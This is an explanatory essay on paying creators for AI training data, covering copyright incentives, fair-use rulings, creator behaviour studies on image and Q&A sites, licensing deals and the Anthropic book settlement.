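# Paying for AI Training Data: Statutory Licences, Collective Management Societies, Shapley Valuation and the Future Supply of Human Work

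## Training data, copyright and the case for paying contributors

Training data is the material a machine-learning system learns from. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it consists mostly of text that people wrote, such as web pages, books, news articles, forum posts and computer code. Image generators train on captioned pictures, and music generators on recordings. To train a language model, software feeds it a passage, compares its guess at the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the right fragment becomes a little more likely. After trillions of such adjustments, the model can produce new text. A much smaller body of data comes from people whom developers pay to write sample answers or rank the model's attempts.

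Developers gathered most of the first AI training data by scraping, the automated downloading of web pages. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Market Design for AI* that developers did so largely without the creators' consent, compensation or credit.

Training a model raises a copyright question before the model produces anything. To train on a novel, a developer has to download the file, store it, clean it and feed it to the software, and each step makes a copy. Copyright gives the owner control over copying, so the developer needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception. The finished model stores numbers rather than the files themselves, but it can sometimes reproduce long passages of a work almost word for word, and that output may be a separate infringement.

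Copyright protects the expression in a work but not its facts, as the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates. Much of what a model learns from text, such as facts, grammar and common word sequences, is therefore unprotected. This makes copyright ownership only a rough guide to whose work helped the model and by how much.

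A *rights holder* owns the copyright in a work and is often a publisher or record label rather than the person who made it. A *contributor* is anyone whose work or data enters a training set, whether or not they hold a copyright. A staff journalist is a contributor, but the newspaper is usually the rights holder, and a payment to the newspaper reaches the journalist only if their contract provides for it.

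### Costly to make, cheap to copy

The economic case for copyright is that a novel may take three years to write, while another copy of the file costs almost nothing. Any number of people can read the text without using it up, and once it is published, it is hard to keep people from reading it. If anyone could sell copies, competition would push the price down towards the cost of copying, and the author would earn little or nothing. Copyright addresses this by giving authors a temporary monopoly on copies. The US Constitution gives the purpose as "to promote the progress of science and useful arts", and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710, the first copyright act, was meant to encourage the writing of "useful books".

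The copyright monopoly encourages people to create, but it also raises prices for readers and requires later creators who want to build on a work to find its owner and bargain. Dai and colleagues call this the incentives-access tradeoff and describe it as the core of American intellectual property law. An AI developer is one of these later creators, but it builds on an unusually large number of works.

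The distinction between the *stock* of existing works and the *flow* of new works produced each year is very important here. Paying for existing works cannot add to the stock, but the expectation of payment can affect the flow. Peukert (2025) builds on this distinction in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, arguing that the economic purpose of copyright is to encourage future works, not to protect the income from old ones.

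A writer who expects a book to earn *R* from readers and to cost *c* in time and money will write it if *R* ≥ *c*. With an expected payment *T* for training use, the condition becomes *R* + *T* ≥ *c*, so the payment changes the outcome only for books whose cost lies between *R* and *R* + *T*. If a book costs £20,000 to write and readers will bring in £18,000, a training payment of £3,000 makes it worth writing. If readers will bring in £25,000, the book is written anyway and the £3,000 is a transfer to its author. AI may also reduce income from readers. If the author loses *L* because readers use a chatbot instead of the book, the condition is *R* − *L* + *T* ≥ *c*, so any payment smaller than *L* leaves writing less attractive than it was before AI.

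A government may still need to consider the stock, because this year's flow is next year's stock. If it reasons every January that last year's books already exist and need no reward, writers who notice will assume *T* is zero, whatever it promises. How a country treats old works is thus some evidence of how it will treat new ones, though a firm rule that pays only for works published after a certain date might give the same assurance for less money. Money for old works can also finance new ones, if a publisher or writer short of cash chooses to spend it that way.

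### Aims that compete with new work

Many rights holders argue for payment on grounds of fairness rather than to encourage future work. They say that companies built valuable products on people's work and that those people deserve a share. This claim concerns past work, so it applies fully to the existing stock, including works by authors who have died or stopped writing. Peukert's approach leaves fairness out, but this is a choice of scope, not a finding against the claim. Someone can accept the whole incentive argument and still want to pay past contributors because they have earned a share.

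Consent is a separate demand from payment. Some writers and artists would refuse to have their work in a training set at any price, perhaps because the model competes with them or because they dislike what people do with it. A scheme that pays them generously but doesn't let them refuse does not meet their objection.

Both must be weighed against the benefits of cheap access. Peukert estimates that the benefit users get from AI, beyond what they pay, is roughly ten times the AI industry's revenue, and argues that users would end up bearing most of the cost of a royalty. On those figures, a badly designed charge could destroy more value than it collects. The digital-rights group EFF argues that learning from existing works is part of freedom of expression, whoever does the learning, and that restrictive rights holders should not be able to endanger it. This argument is strongest for a student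 or a small research group, and weaker for a company with billions in revenue, which can pay for its inputs and still express itself.

### The vocabulary of payment

A law on training data must first settle when developers may use a work. A *text-and-data-mining exception* lets people copy works for automated analysis without permission. Some exceptions come with an *opt-out*, under which developers may use a work unless its owner objects. Under *opt-in*, they may use it only if the owner agrees, as in ordinary copyright. Under a *statutory licence*, the law itself permits the use of all works of a kind without their owners' consent, in return for a payment that a public body sets.

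Owners can also license their rights together through a *collective management society*, which collects the fees and divides them among the owners. Songwriters have long relied on such societies to collect from radio stations. By law, a society's *extended collective licence* also covers owners who are not members, though they usually have a right to withdraw.

A scheme for paying contributors needs a *royalty base* and a *payout rule*. The royalty base is the quantity on which a royalty is charged, such as a developer's revenue, the number of works it copied or the outputs it sold. The payout rule is the formula that divides the collected money among contributors. One candidate is based on the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is a player's average added value over all the orders in which a group could be assembled. Applying anything like it to AI requires *data attribution*, which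 is estimating how much particular training data affected a model or one of its outputs.

*Synthetic data* is training data that a model produced, and developers who use more of it can sometimes buy less human work. A *monopsony* is a market in which one buyer, or a few, can hold the price down. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a contributor selling alone may have little choice but to accept the price they offer.

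### The law in late 2026

#### The United States

American law has no specific rule for AI training. Developers rely on *fair use*, a defence under which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours "transformative" uses, which put the work to a new purpose.

Two federal judges in California applied the fair use test to language models in the same week of June 2025. Each found training highly transformative on the facts before him (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025, *Fair Use and AI Training*). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training was fair use, as was converting printed books that Anthropic had bought into digital files, but that building a permanent "central library" out of pirated copies was not. Alsup refused Anthropic an early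 appeal that August, and the parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria treated Meta's downloads and its training as a single use because he considered training the ultimate purpose of every download, as Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains. He wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works and so weaken the motive to write. Meta won narrowly, because the plaintiffs failed to bring evidence of this harm. Contreras (2026) summarises Chhabria's position as "usually not fair use". Alsup had dismissed much the same concern, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. The two judges agree about the purpose of training but disagree about the incentive theory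 of copyright, or at least about whether a court may apply it to competition from a machine.

An appeal in the Meta litigation is likely. In July 2026 Judge Chhabria declined to allow an early appeal of one part of his ruling, in an order reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He conceded that the question of the pirated downloads "is a difficult one" but expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the Meta cases, which would let the appeals court consider all the issues together.

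The first appellate ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross commissioned about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages that the drafters labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, since Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a highly similar purpose. The decision shows that training is not always fair use, but it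 does less to settle the larger cases, because Ross's system returned existing passages rather than generating new text. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection where an idea can be put in only a few ways.

Both California judges refused to count the fees that authors might have charged for training as harm to the authors' market. They found the argument circular, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so accepting it would defeat fair use every time. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York, argues that robust licensing markets for AI training now exist and that harm to them counts. If courts come to agree, each licence that a developer signs will make it harder for the next developer to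 go without one. Motions on fair use were pending in the New York case in late October 2026. On 30 October, a California judge hearing the music publishers' suit against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

#### The European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which predates the current models, lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, including commercial mining, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations. In a photographer's suit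 against LAION, a nonprofit that compiled a large image dataset, a German court ruled that the dataset fell within the mining exceptions. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) listed the case at the appeal stage in February 2026.

Copyright owners receive no payment under the exception. Peukert ranks an exception with opt-out as the worst of the options because objections shrink the stock of usable works while nobody funds the creation of new ones. That is a little harsh, since an owner who opts out can then sell a licence. The rule can therefore produce payment for owners large enough to bargain, though a single illustrator who opts out mostly just keeps their work out of the training data.

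#### The United Kingdom

British law has a text and data mining exception only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation and proposed a broad exception with an opt-out, close to the European rule. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected it. Creative workers and companies feared that the exception would undermine the value of their work and thought an opt-out impractical, while some in the technology sector complained that it would still be stricter than the rules in other countries. The totals are a poor measure of public opinion, since most responses came from the rights holders' side and many followed template letters, but the proposal had little support on either side.

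On 18 March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out exception was no longer its preferred way forward, but it did not propose a replacement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the evidence on copyright's effect on AI development as limited and uncertain, and proposes to leave the licensing market alone for now. Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, notes that a narrower exception, if Parliament passed one, could still come with a statutory payment to rights holders.

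### Three tests for a payment scheme

No major jurisdiction has settled how developers should pay, so the proposals have to stand on their merits, and three practical questions sort them.

To collect the money, somebody must be able to identify the developers who owe it, measure the royalty base without relying on the developers' own figures, and enforce the debt against companies that trained their models in another country. Collection must also cost much less than it brings in.

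A fund of $100 million split evenly among 100 million works would pay $1 per work, and finding the owner, checking the claim and sending the money may cost more than that. Unequal shares would give some contributors a worthwhile amount, but the scheme would then need a payout rule that contributors accept and that can be computed.

The hardest question to answer is whether a payment scheme encourages new work worth having, because the money must reach people who are deciding whether to make something and must reward work that readers and models lack. A flat fee per work fails the second condition. It pays as much for a page that a chatbot wrote in four seconds as for a month of reporting, so it encourages people who want the fee to generate pages with a chatbot.

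## How creators have responded when their work was used to train AI

Payment can encourage new work only if people adjust what they make to what they expect to get for it. Some of the clearest evidence that AI changes what people make comes from picture-sharing websites, because several of them changed their AI policies on known dates. Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to compare members affected by a change with members who were not. If the affected artists go from 10 pictures a month to 6 while the comparison group goes from 10 to 9, the estimated effect is a loss of 3 pictures a month rather than 4, because one would probably have been lost anyway. The method subtracts changes common to both groups, so it can miss an effect of AI that both groups felt. It can also mix together several effects that only one group felt.

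### Photographers on Unsplash

Unsplash is a stock image site where photographers let anyone download their pictures free. In the summer of 2020 it released 25,000 of those pictures as a dataset for commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon, Haese et al., 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. The May 2025 version covers 8,298 included accounts and 3,754 others. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards the included photographers were more likely to leave the site, and they uploaded 37% fewer pictures than expected from the comparison group.

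The fall was 22% for photographers with one picture in the dataset and 45% for those with several. A larger fall in the second group is what one would expect if inclusion caused it, but those photographers were probably also busier and more professional to begin with, and professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors.

The timing helps narrow down the cause. Uploads were 34% lower before August 2022 and 49% lower after it, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion came into wide use. The public had no such tools in the first two years, so the photographers cannot have been losing customers to them. After that, competition from the generators should have hurt photographers outside the dataset about as much as those in it, so comparing the two groups largely removes that effect. The remaining drop is mostly a reaction to inclusion itself. Esade's *How AI could discourage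 the creativity it depends on*, a summary from a co-author's business school, points out that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons.

Peukert's report for the European Parliament gives a much smaller decline for the same study, roughly 20%. According to its technical appendix, the estimated fall from a baseline of 2.90 was 1.01 after the release and a further 0.41 after August 2022. The report's figure is the second fall as a share of the 1.90 that remained after the first, which is 21%. Measured from the original baseline, the whole fall is 49%. The 21% measures only how much more these photographers held back once image generators were in public use, and Peukert's model of royalties treats it as the gap that payment has to fill. This also weakens the report's observation that four studies of picture sites found strikingly similar effects of about a fifth, because the full effect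 on Unsplash was about half.

The quality of the new pictures changed much less than their number. According to Esade, the release reduced the variety of new images by around 4% over three years and raised repetition by 2.5%. Many of the missing photographs probably resembled pictures that other people kept uploading. This matters for payment because a developer loses little when one of many people photographing sunsets stops uploading, but more when the only person photographing a particular town does.

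Many of the photographers also post on Instagram, and their activity there did not change significantly. So there is no sign that they gave up photography or moved their Unsplash output to Instagram. They supplied less to Unsplash, which had handed their work to AI developers. The included photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which explicitly keeps images out of AI training. Unsplash+ is both commercial and closed to training, so it is unclear which of the two attracted them.

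### Art sites that took a position on AI

On 11 November 2022 the art platform DeviantArt introduced an AI image generator, and its members' artworks became training data by default. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared the site's digital artists with its craft artists, who do not use AI. After the launch, the digital artists published 21% fewer artworks than the craft artists' output would predict.

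This comparison is harder to interpret than the one on Unsplash because digital artists faced two changes on the same day: a default that put their work into training data, and a tool that let anyone make similar work. Someone who posts photographs of hand-thrown pots has little to fear from the tool. The 21% may therefore reflect objection to training, fear of competition, or both. Some artists certainly objected, as Lin's slides from January 2025 mention protests against AI on the art sites DeviantArt, ArtStation and Lofter.

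In March 2023, the Chinese platform Lofter opened an AI profile-picture generator to the public. Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese platform, banned AI-generated artwork. Huang, Fu and Ghose found in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* that creators became less active on Lofter after the launch and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after the ban. The marketing research institute MSI, summarising a talk by Fu, reports that activity on Lofter fell by more than 15% and that the increase on Graffiti Kingdom was temporary.

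Creators who were popular, posted on several platforms or disliked AI cut back more than others on Lofter, according to the abstract that Compass Lexecon (2026) republished. In their posts they worried that AI would replace them, that its pictures were poor, and that the tool infringed copyright. RADII's *Creatives in China Are Pissed About Lofter's A.I. Art Generator* reported that some artists threatened to quit because they thought the tool did not respect their rights. Huang and colleagues conclude that creators responded more to what each platform said about AI's role than to a particular tool's features.

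If that is right, it complicates the case for payment. Graffiti Kingdom's ban on AI pictures raised activity on the site, although artists were not paid and the ban did not cover training. Some artists evidently wanted a platform that supported them. Some of the activity Lofter lost probably moved to other sites, since creators with accounts elsewhere were among those who cut back most.

### Competition from AI pictures

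Some declines in human output would probably have happened even if every developer had licensed its training data. Peukert's report describes a working paper by Goldberg and Lam (2025) on a stock image marketplace, where the number of images made without AI fell by about 20% after the marketplace began accepting AI-generated pictures. AI pictures mainly crowded out creators of lower-quality work, while newcomers using AI raised variety, quality and sales, so buyers were better off. The public does not necessarily lose when people make fewer pictures without AI, at least in the short run, and a payment that kept the weakest photographers in business would reverse an improvement. In the longer run, however, future models may lack original work to learn from.

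Evidence from Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site, also points to competition. Illustrators there often draw characters from existing franchises, such as Pokémon, and AI pictures flooded some franchises more than others. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators working on the most affected franchises reduced their uploads disproportionately. The more exposed illustrators also began to avoid tags common on AI pictures and to draw from a wider range of franchises, which looks like an attempt to spread their risk. Resentment of AI training does not easily explain these differences, because illustrators who drew different characters had much the same reasons to resent it. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, notes that creators who did not use AI lost the most attention from viewers, while some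 who did use it cut their costs.

Freelancers who work to order have lost business too. Peukert cites studies of freelance platforms where demand for translation, writing and graphic design fell, along with employment and earnings. On one platform, though, demand for AI-related coding grew by 24%. In real advertising campaigns, about half of the AI-generated stock photos drew more clicks than human-made ones, by up to 50%, and the other half drew fewer, by up to 25%. These comparisons used older image generators than those now on sale, so they probably understate the competition illustrators and photographers face today.

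Customers rarely get a free copy of a work by extracting it from a model. According to Peukert, reconstructing the first Harry Potter book from a language model would take at least 17 minutes, about $30 and considerable technical skill, while a used copy costs less than $2. Creators instead lose sales to new pictures and texts that serve the same purpose, so even a strict ban on verbatim output would do little for an illustrator who is losing commissions.

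### Questions, answers and news

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions without pay. Several studies that Peukert cites found that activity there declined markedly after the release of ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to users who read AI answers instead of helping to produce new ones. This can happen even if no programmer objects to AI training. A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot has no reason to post the question, so the volunteer who would have answered it never sees it. Some of the lost questions were presumably repeats. Losing questions about new software is more serious, because current chatbots cannot yet answer them well from their training data and future chatbots will need the answers.

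News publishers face a similar problem with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. According to Dai and colleagues, a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) found that the summaries divert traffic from the publishers whose pages they draw on. But an earlier working paper by Duch-Brown, Peukert and others (2025) found that overall traffic to news outlets remained stable in the United States after Google launched the feature, relative to the European Union, where it was not yet available.

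Both results can be right. Readers may click less often when a summary answers their question, even if a newspaper's total traffic hardly changes because much of it comes from elsewhere. The transatlantic comparison is also crude, since its estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed American news traffic, such as an election. The experiment is better evidence of how a summary affects clicks, while the wider comparison is more useful for judging how much this mattered to news outlets as a group at the time.

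Peukert is fairly optimistic about news, partly because of evidence from Google News, which lists headlines from many publishers. Visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8% to 14% after the service closed there, and German outlets that opted in to it gained 8%. Visits to news sites also rose when ChatGPT began to show links, though readers viewed fewer pages per visit. The comparison with Google News is imperfect because a headline gives readers a reason to click, and a good summary may remove it. These results also cover only traffic. A newsroom that loses readers loses advertising and subscriptions, but the results don't show how many fewer stories it then publishes.

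### What payment could repair

Peukert concedes that none of the picture-site studies can establish whether creators acted for economic reasons. People may cut back because they object to unpaid use of their work, because AI products take their customers, or because AI answers take their readers. Others have not cut back but have moved their work somewhere developers cannot reach. Paying creators would address some of these problems much better than others.

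#### Objection to unpaid use

A fee should satisfy creators who mind mainly about the money. The Unsplash photographers are the best test case because competition explains so little of their behaviour. But they were giving their pictures away before the dataset existed, so the lack of a fee can hardly be the whole explanation. A photographer who is happy for a charity to use a picture free may still resent its use in a machine that imitates photographers, and a fee would not meet that objection. Upload figures cannot show how many photographers wanted a fee and how many wanted a veto.

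#### Lost sales

When creators lose customers to AI, a training payment keeps them working only if it replaces enough of the lost income. Suppose an illustrator earns £30,000 a year from commissions, needs £25,000 to stay in the trade, and loses £12,000 of work to image generators. A training payment of £500 would be too little, and £7,000 would be just enough, but only if she had to keep drawing to receive it. If the money is for pictures already in the dataset, she can take it and retrain as a teacher. Payment may even speed up the replacement of human work. In the theoretical model of *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), compensation changes the price that a platform sets for creators' content, and some creators end up better off supplying training data for the AI that replaced their sales.

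#### Lost readers

A newspaper makes money from its readers, so a large enough licence fee can make up for losing them. Many people on Pixiv and Stack Overflow post largely for the audience, and a small payment is a poor substitute for it. Payment has another problem on Stack Overflow, which is short of questions. Paying people to answer would not produce more questions, and paying people to ask would produce many that are not worth answering.

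#### Work that moves behind a wall

When an owner withdraws a work from open access, people may still enjoy it, but developers and anyone who used the open version lose out. Payment suits this case because a developer can offer the owner a price. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), whose findings appear in the parliamentary report, found that existing opt-out tools cover huge numbers of works but that a small number of rights holders, such as stock photography sites, account for most of their use. Having so few sellers should make bargaining easier. It also means that the withdrawn works differ systematically from the rest, so a model trained only on the remainder learns from an unrepresentative sample.

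Peukert points out that rights holders may overestimate what AI costs them, because the true effect is hard to measure, and may then invest less in new work than the facts justify. A dependable payment might reassure them, even where it replaces little lost income. By the same reasoning, a payment that creators consider insultingly small could discourage investment further.

### Does more money bring more work?

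All the studies above measure how people respond to AI. The evidence on how people respond to being paid is older, and Peukert's report surveys it. Towse (1996) found that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it, as one would expect if many artists have a second job and extra income lets them work fewer hours at it.

Parts of Italy acquired copyright when Napoleon exported French law to them. Giorcelli and Moser (2020) found that both the number and the quality of new operas then rose substantially. It is fairly clear that copyright caused the rise, because the law came with French rule and not through lobbying by an already thriving opera business.

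Extending existing copyright has done much less to encourage new work. Britain's Copyright Act of 1814 and the American extension of 1998 raised prices, reduced availability, and cost readers more than rights holders gained. Pollock (2009) found that still longer terms have a negligible effect on incentives. The extra income comes too late to be worth much when the author is writing. The 1998 law lengthened the standard term from fifty to seventy years after the author's death. If a novelist writes a book at 40 and dies at 80, that income begins ninety years after she writes it. At 5% interest, £100 in ninety years is worth about £1.24 today.

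A training payment could resemble either case, depending on its design. A fee that arrives within a year or two of publication and is large relative to the creator's other income is somewhat like the introduction of copyright in Italy. A few pounds on top of ordinary earnings, or a fee for works that are decades old, is more like an extension of the copyright term. The opera result is therefore good evidence that some payment can raise output, but not that a small one will.

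The supply of new work also depends on what it costs to make, as the history of file-sharing illustrates. From the late 1990s people copied music and films illegally on a huge scale. Some studies found that this caused no lost sales, and others found losses of between 3.5% and 64%. Over the same years the number of new books, songs and films grew enormously, because digital tools made them much cheaper to produce and distribute. Many works earned less, but the cost of making them often fell by more.

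AI tools could have a similar effect. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), the use of an AI tool cut the time spent on professional writing tasks by about 40% and raised quality by nearly 20%. The number of new works may well rise without any training payments, as it did in the stock image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. However, studies of people who create with AI suggest that the average work becomes less novel, even though some people produce work further from anything that existed before. A payment scheme that aims only at more works would subsidise output that AI already makes easier to produce.

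Payment can also discourage people. Frey and Jegen (2001) review evidence that it can crowd out the motives that lead people to volunteer, perform civic duties or give blood. Peukert thinks this evidence bears little on art, given Towse's finding. But most of the people in the AI studies look more like volunteers than like Towse's artists. They share photographs free, draw Pokémon for other fans and answer strangers' questions about code. Someone who does this for pleasure or recognition may welcome thanks but feel insulted by a payment of 40 pence. This is an argument from analogy, and the Unsplash photographers who moved to a paid service suggest that it does not hold for everyone, but it gives a reason to expect professionals and hobbyists to respond differently to the same payment.

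Even professionals will respond only to money that reaches them. Publishers, labels and other intermediaries keep a large share of copyright income, and Towse (2006) suspected that copyright mainly benefits "the 'humdrum' side of the cultural industries rather than the creators". According to Towse, collecting societies also pay little to artists other than the top few stars.

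## What AI developers already pay for: licensing deals, settlements and commissioned data

AI developers already spend well over a billion dollars a year on human work, although no law sets a price for it. Some of the money goes to access to existing works, and some goes to settling lawsuits over works that developers took without permission. A fast-growing share goes to people paid by the hour to write new material, and this is the only part that depends directly on new work.

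### Licences from publishers, record companies and image libraries

Rob Kelly's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Media and the Machine, 2026) lists 91 publicly reported deals between January 2023 and June 2026. News organisations signed 48 of them, music and audio companies 16, and owners of images or video 12. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. By September the list had 99 entries, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) notes that CREATe, a research centre in Glasgow, had already counted 120 by December 2025. The total therefore depends on what counts as a deal. A former dealmaker at Meta told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, but this is a guess.

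Spending is harder to measure because most sellers keep their prices secret. The UK government's *Copyright and AI Impact Assessment* (2026) cites a market-research figure of £2.2 billion for worldwide sales of AI training datasets, about 1% of all investment in AI in 2024. That figure probably includes much besides copyright licences. The trade site Everything-PR, Quartz (2026) and the dataset *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* list individual deal prices that companies disclosed or journalists uncovered.

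| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles, for a chatbot and for training | Everything-PR |
| Shutterstock | Large technology companies | $25 million to $50 million per deal | Images and video | Quartz |
| Wiley | Undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million | Academic and professional publishing | Quartz |
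| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | $16 million | Magazine content | *Major AI Training Data Deals* |
| Informa (Taylor & Francis) | Microsoft | $10 million initial fee | Access to academic publishing | Quartz |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years | Nonfiction whose authors opt in | *Major AI Training Data Deals* |

Such lists contain errors. The dataset gives Informa's income from Microsoft as $450 million a year, but Quartz reports that Informa expected just over $75 million from all its AI business in the year of the deal.

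Lawsuits often end in licences. Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group sued the makers of AI music generators before signing with Udio and Suno in the autumn of 2025. The Brazilian newspaper group Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal in June 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Anthropic, which had relied on fair use while its rivals paid, made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

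In early deals, developers mostly bought training data for a flat annual fee. Newer deals increasingly cover *retrieval*, in which a chatbot looks up current articles to answer a user's question. Media and the Machine counted 2 retrieval deals in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Developers still buy training rights. CNN said in October 2026 that Google would pay to train AI on its content (Keys (2026), in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*). But some announced deals may not cover training. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* notes that the Guardian's arrangement centres on real-time access and visibility in ChatGPT, with no reference to training rights. A count of licensing deals therefore overstates how many publishers earn money from training.

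The move to live access probably helps new work. A feed of current news depends on reporters, so a publisher that lets its reporting decline risks losing the fee at renewal. Until then, a flat fee pays the publisher nothing extra for another good story. Payment by use comes closer to rewarding individual stories. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective scheme of this kind. Payments under the scheme depend on how much an AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher (Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

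Developers pay mainly for material they can't otherwise get. Roxanne Carter of Google told the Lords committee that the company did not believe it should license freely available web content for training, though she saw a market for archives, specialised datasets and content whose owners had opted out. The UK government likewise found that most deals involved large rights holders and mainly covered restricted or private material. Reddit, the discussion site, used to let crawlers copy its pages, but it later required authorisation and has since signed major deals with OpenAI and Google. Reema Selhi of DACS, a society for visual artists, described many of the announced licences as "content deals rather than copyright licences", meaning that developers pay for delivery of the files and not for the right to copy them. On this evidence, the price of a work depends heavily on how well its owner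 can restrict access to it. An illustrator whose portfolio is open to everyone online has almost nothing to withhold, even if the pictures were very useful in training a model.

### Small payments that software can collect

Developers scrape the web with crawlers, programs that move from page to page, and website owners can try to block them. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and runs part of the internet's infrastructure, now blocks AI crawlers by default on creators' sites unless the developer pays. Under its pay-per-crawl system, the site owner sets a flat price, and the developer pays it when its crawler requests access. Nobody has to negotiate, so even very small sites can take part, though they may earn very little. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, copying all 3,000 pages of a local history site would cost $3. Retrieval could bring in more, since crawlers return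 to pages that users keep asking about.

The charge works only where the owner controls the site. A photographer who posts on social media depends on that platform's rules, and some platforms remove the data that identifies the photographer. Some developers may ignore the block, and the charge brings in nothing for pages they copied years ago. The UK government cites an estimate that 79% of leading news sites have some protection against AI scraping, but that only a minority of all sites have full protection.

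Shutterstock, the stock image library, licenses its pictures to developers as datasets and shares part of the revenue with contributors through a Contributor Fund. Chaimanowong describes the basic payout rule as a percentage of revenue, divided in proportion to the volume each person contributed. Shutterstock has an account for every contributor, so it already knows whom to pay. Its chief executive expected $138 million from AI licensing in 2024, up from $104 million in 2023. As an illustration, if it passed on a fifth of the $138 million and split it equally among 400 million pictures, each picture would earn about 7 cents, and a photographer with 1,000 pictures would receive $69.

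A contributor can raise this payment by uploading more, so it rewards new pictures, unlike a lump sum for an archive. Like any flat fee per work, it also rewards machine-made pictures, and Chaimanowong warns that a platform that cannot detect them may pay for large volumes of them.

### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit. After Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A federal court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi, if they had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Registration had to be within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication.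 Anthropic had reportedly downloaded about 7 million copies, and 482,460 works remained after duplicates and ineligible books were removed.

Every title receives the same amount, about $3,000. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the default for trade and university press books is an even split between author and publisher, unless either side points to a contract with different terms. Authors who own all their rights, such as self-published ones, keep the full amount. Textbook authors have no default and must rely on their contracts. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first instalment was $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the total, and began to reach authors in the week of 23 November 2026. An author on the default split gets about $1,100 now and perhaps $470 later. The balance depends on Anthropic's final deposit,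 due within 30 days of its stock market flotation in mid-November. Payment is delayed for works whose owners disagree about the split, and a court-appointed special master decides the cases they cannot settle.

The settlement has worked very well as a test of whether hundreds of thousands of owners can be found and paid. The administrator drew on authors' associations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases, and sent notices to 594,945 people. Owners claimed 91.3% of the works, against about 10% in a typical class action. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator expected to spend about $15 million, which is 1% of the fund or roughly $31 per listed work. Legal fees cost far more, with a cap of 25% of the fund before expenses. Administrative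 costs were low in large part because each book already had an identifying number and an entry in a public register, which a photograph on a blog usually lacks.

The settlement's $3,000 per book is a poor measure of a book's value as training data, because the judge certified the class over piracy, not training. He compared the figure with the $750 minimum that American law sets for damages in ordinary infringement. Under his earlier ruling, Anthropic could have trained on each book for the cover price of one copy. A three-year licence through HarperCollins could bring in more, $5,000 per book shared between author and publisher. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future use and leaves owners free to sue over its models' outputs.

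Owners withdrew only 1,802 works, less than half a percent of the list. Very few refuse a sizeable payment on principle once their work has been copied, though more might refuse if a developer asked first.

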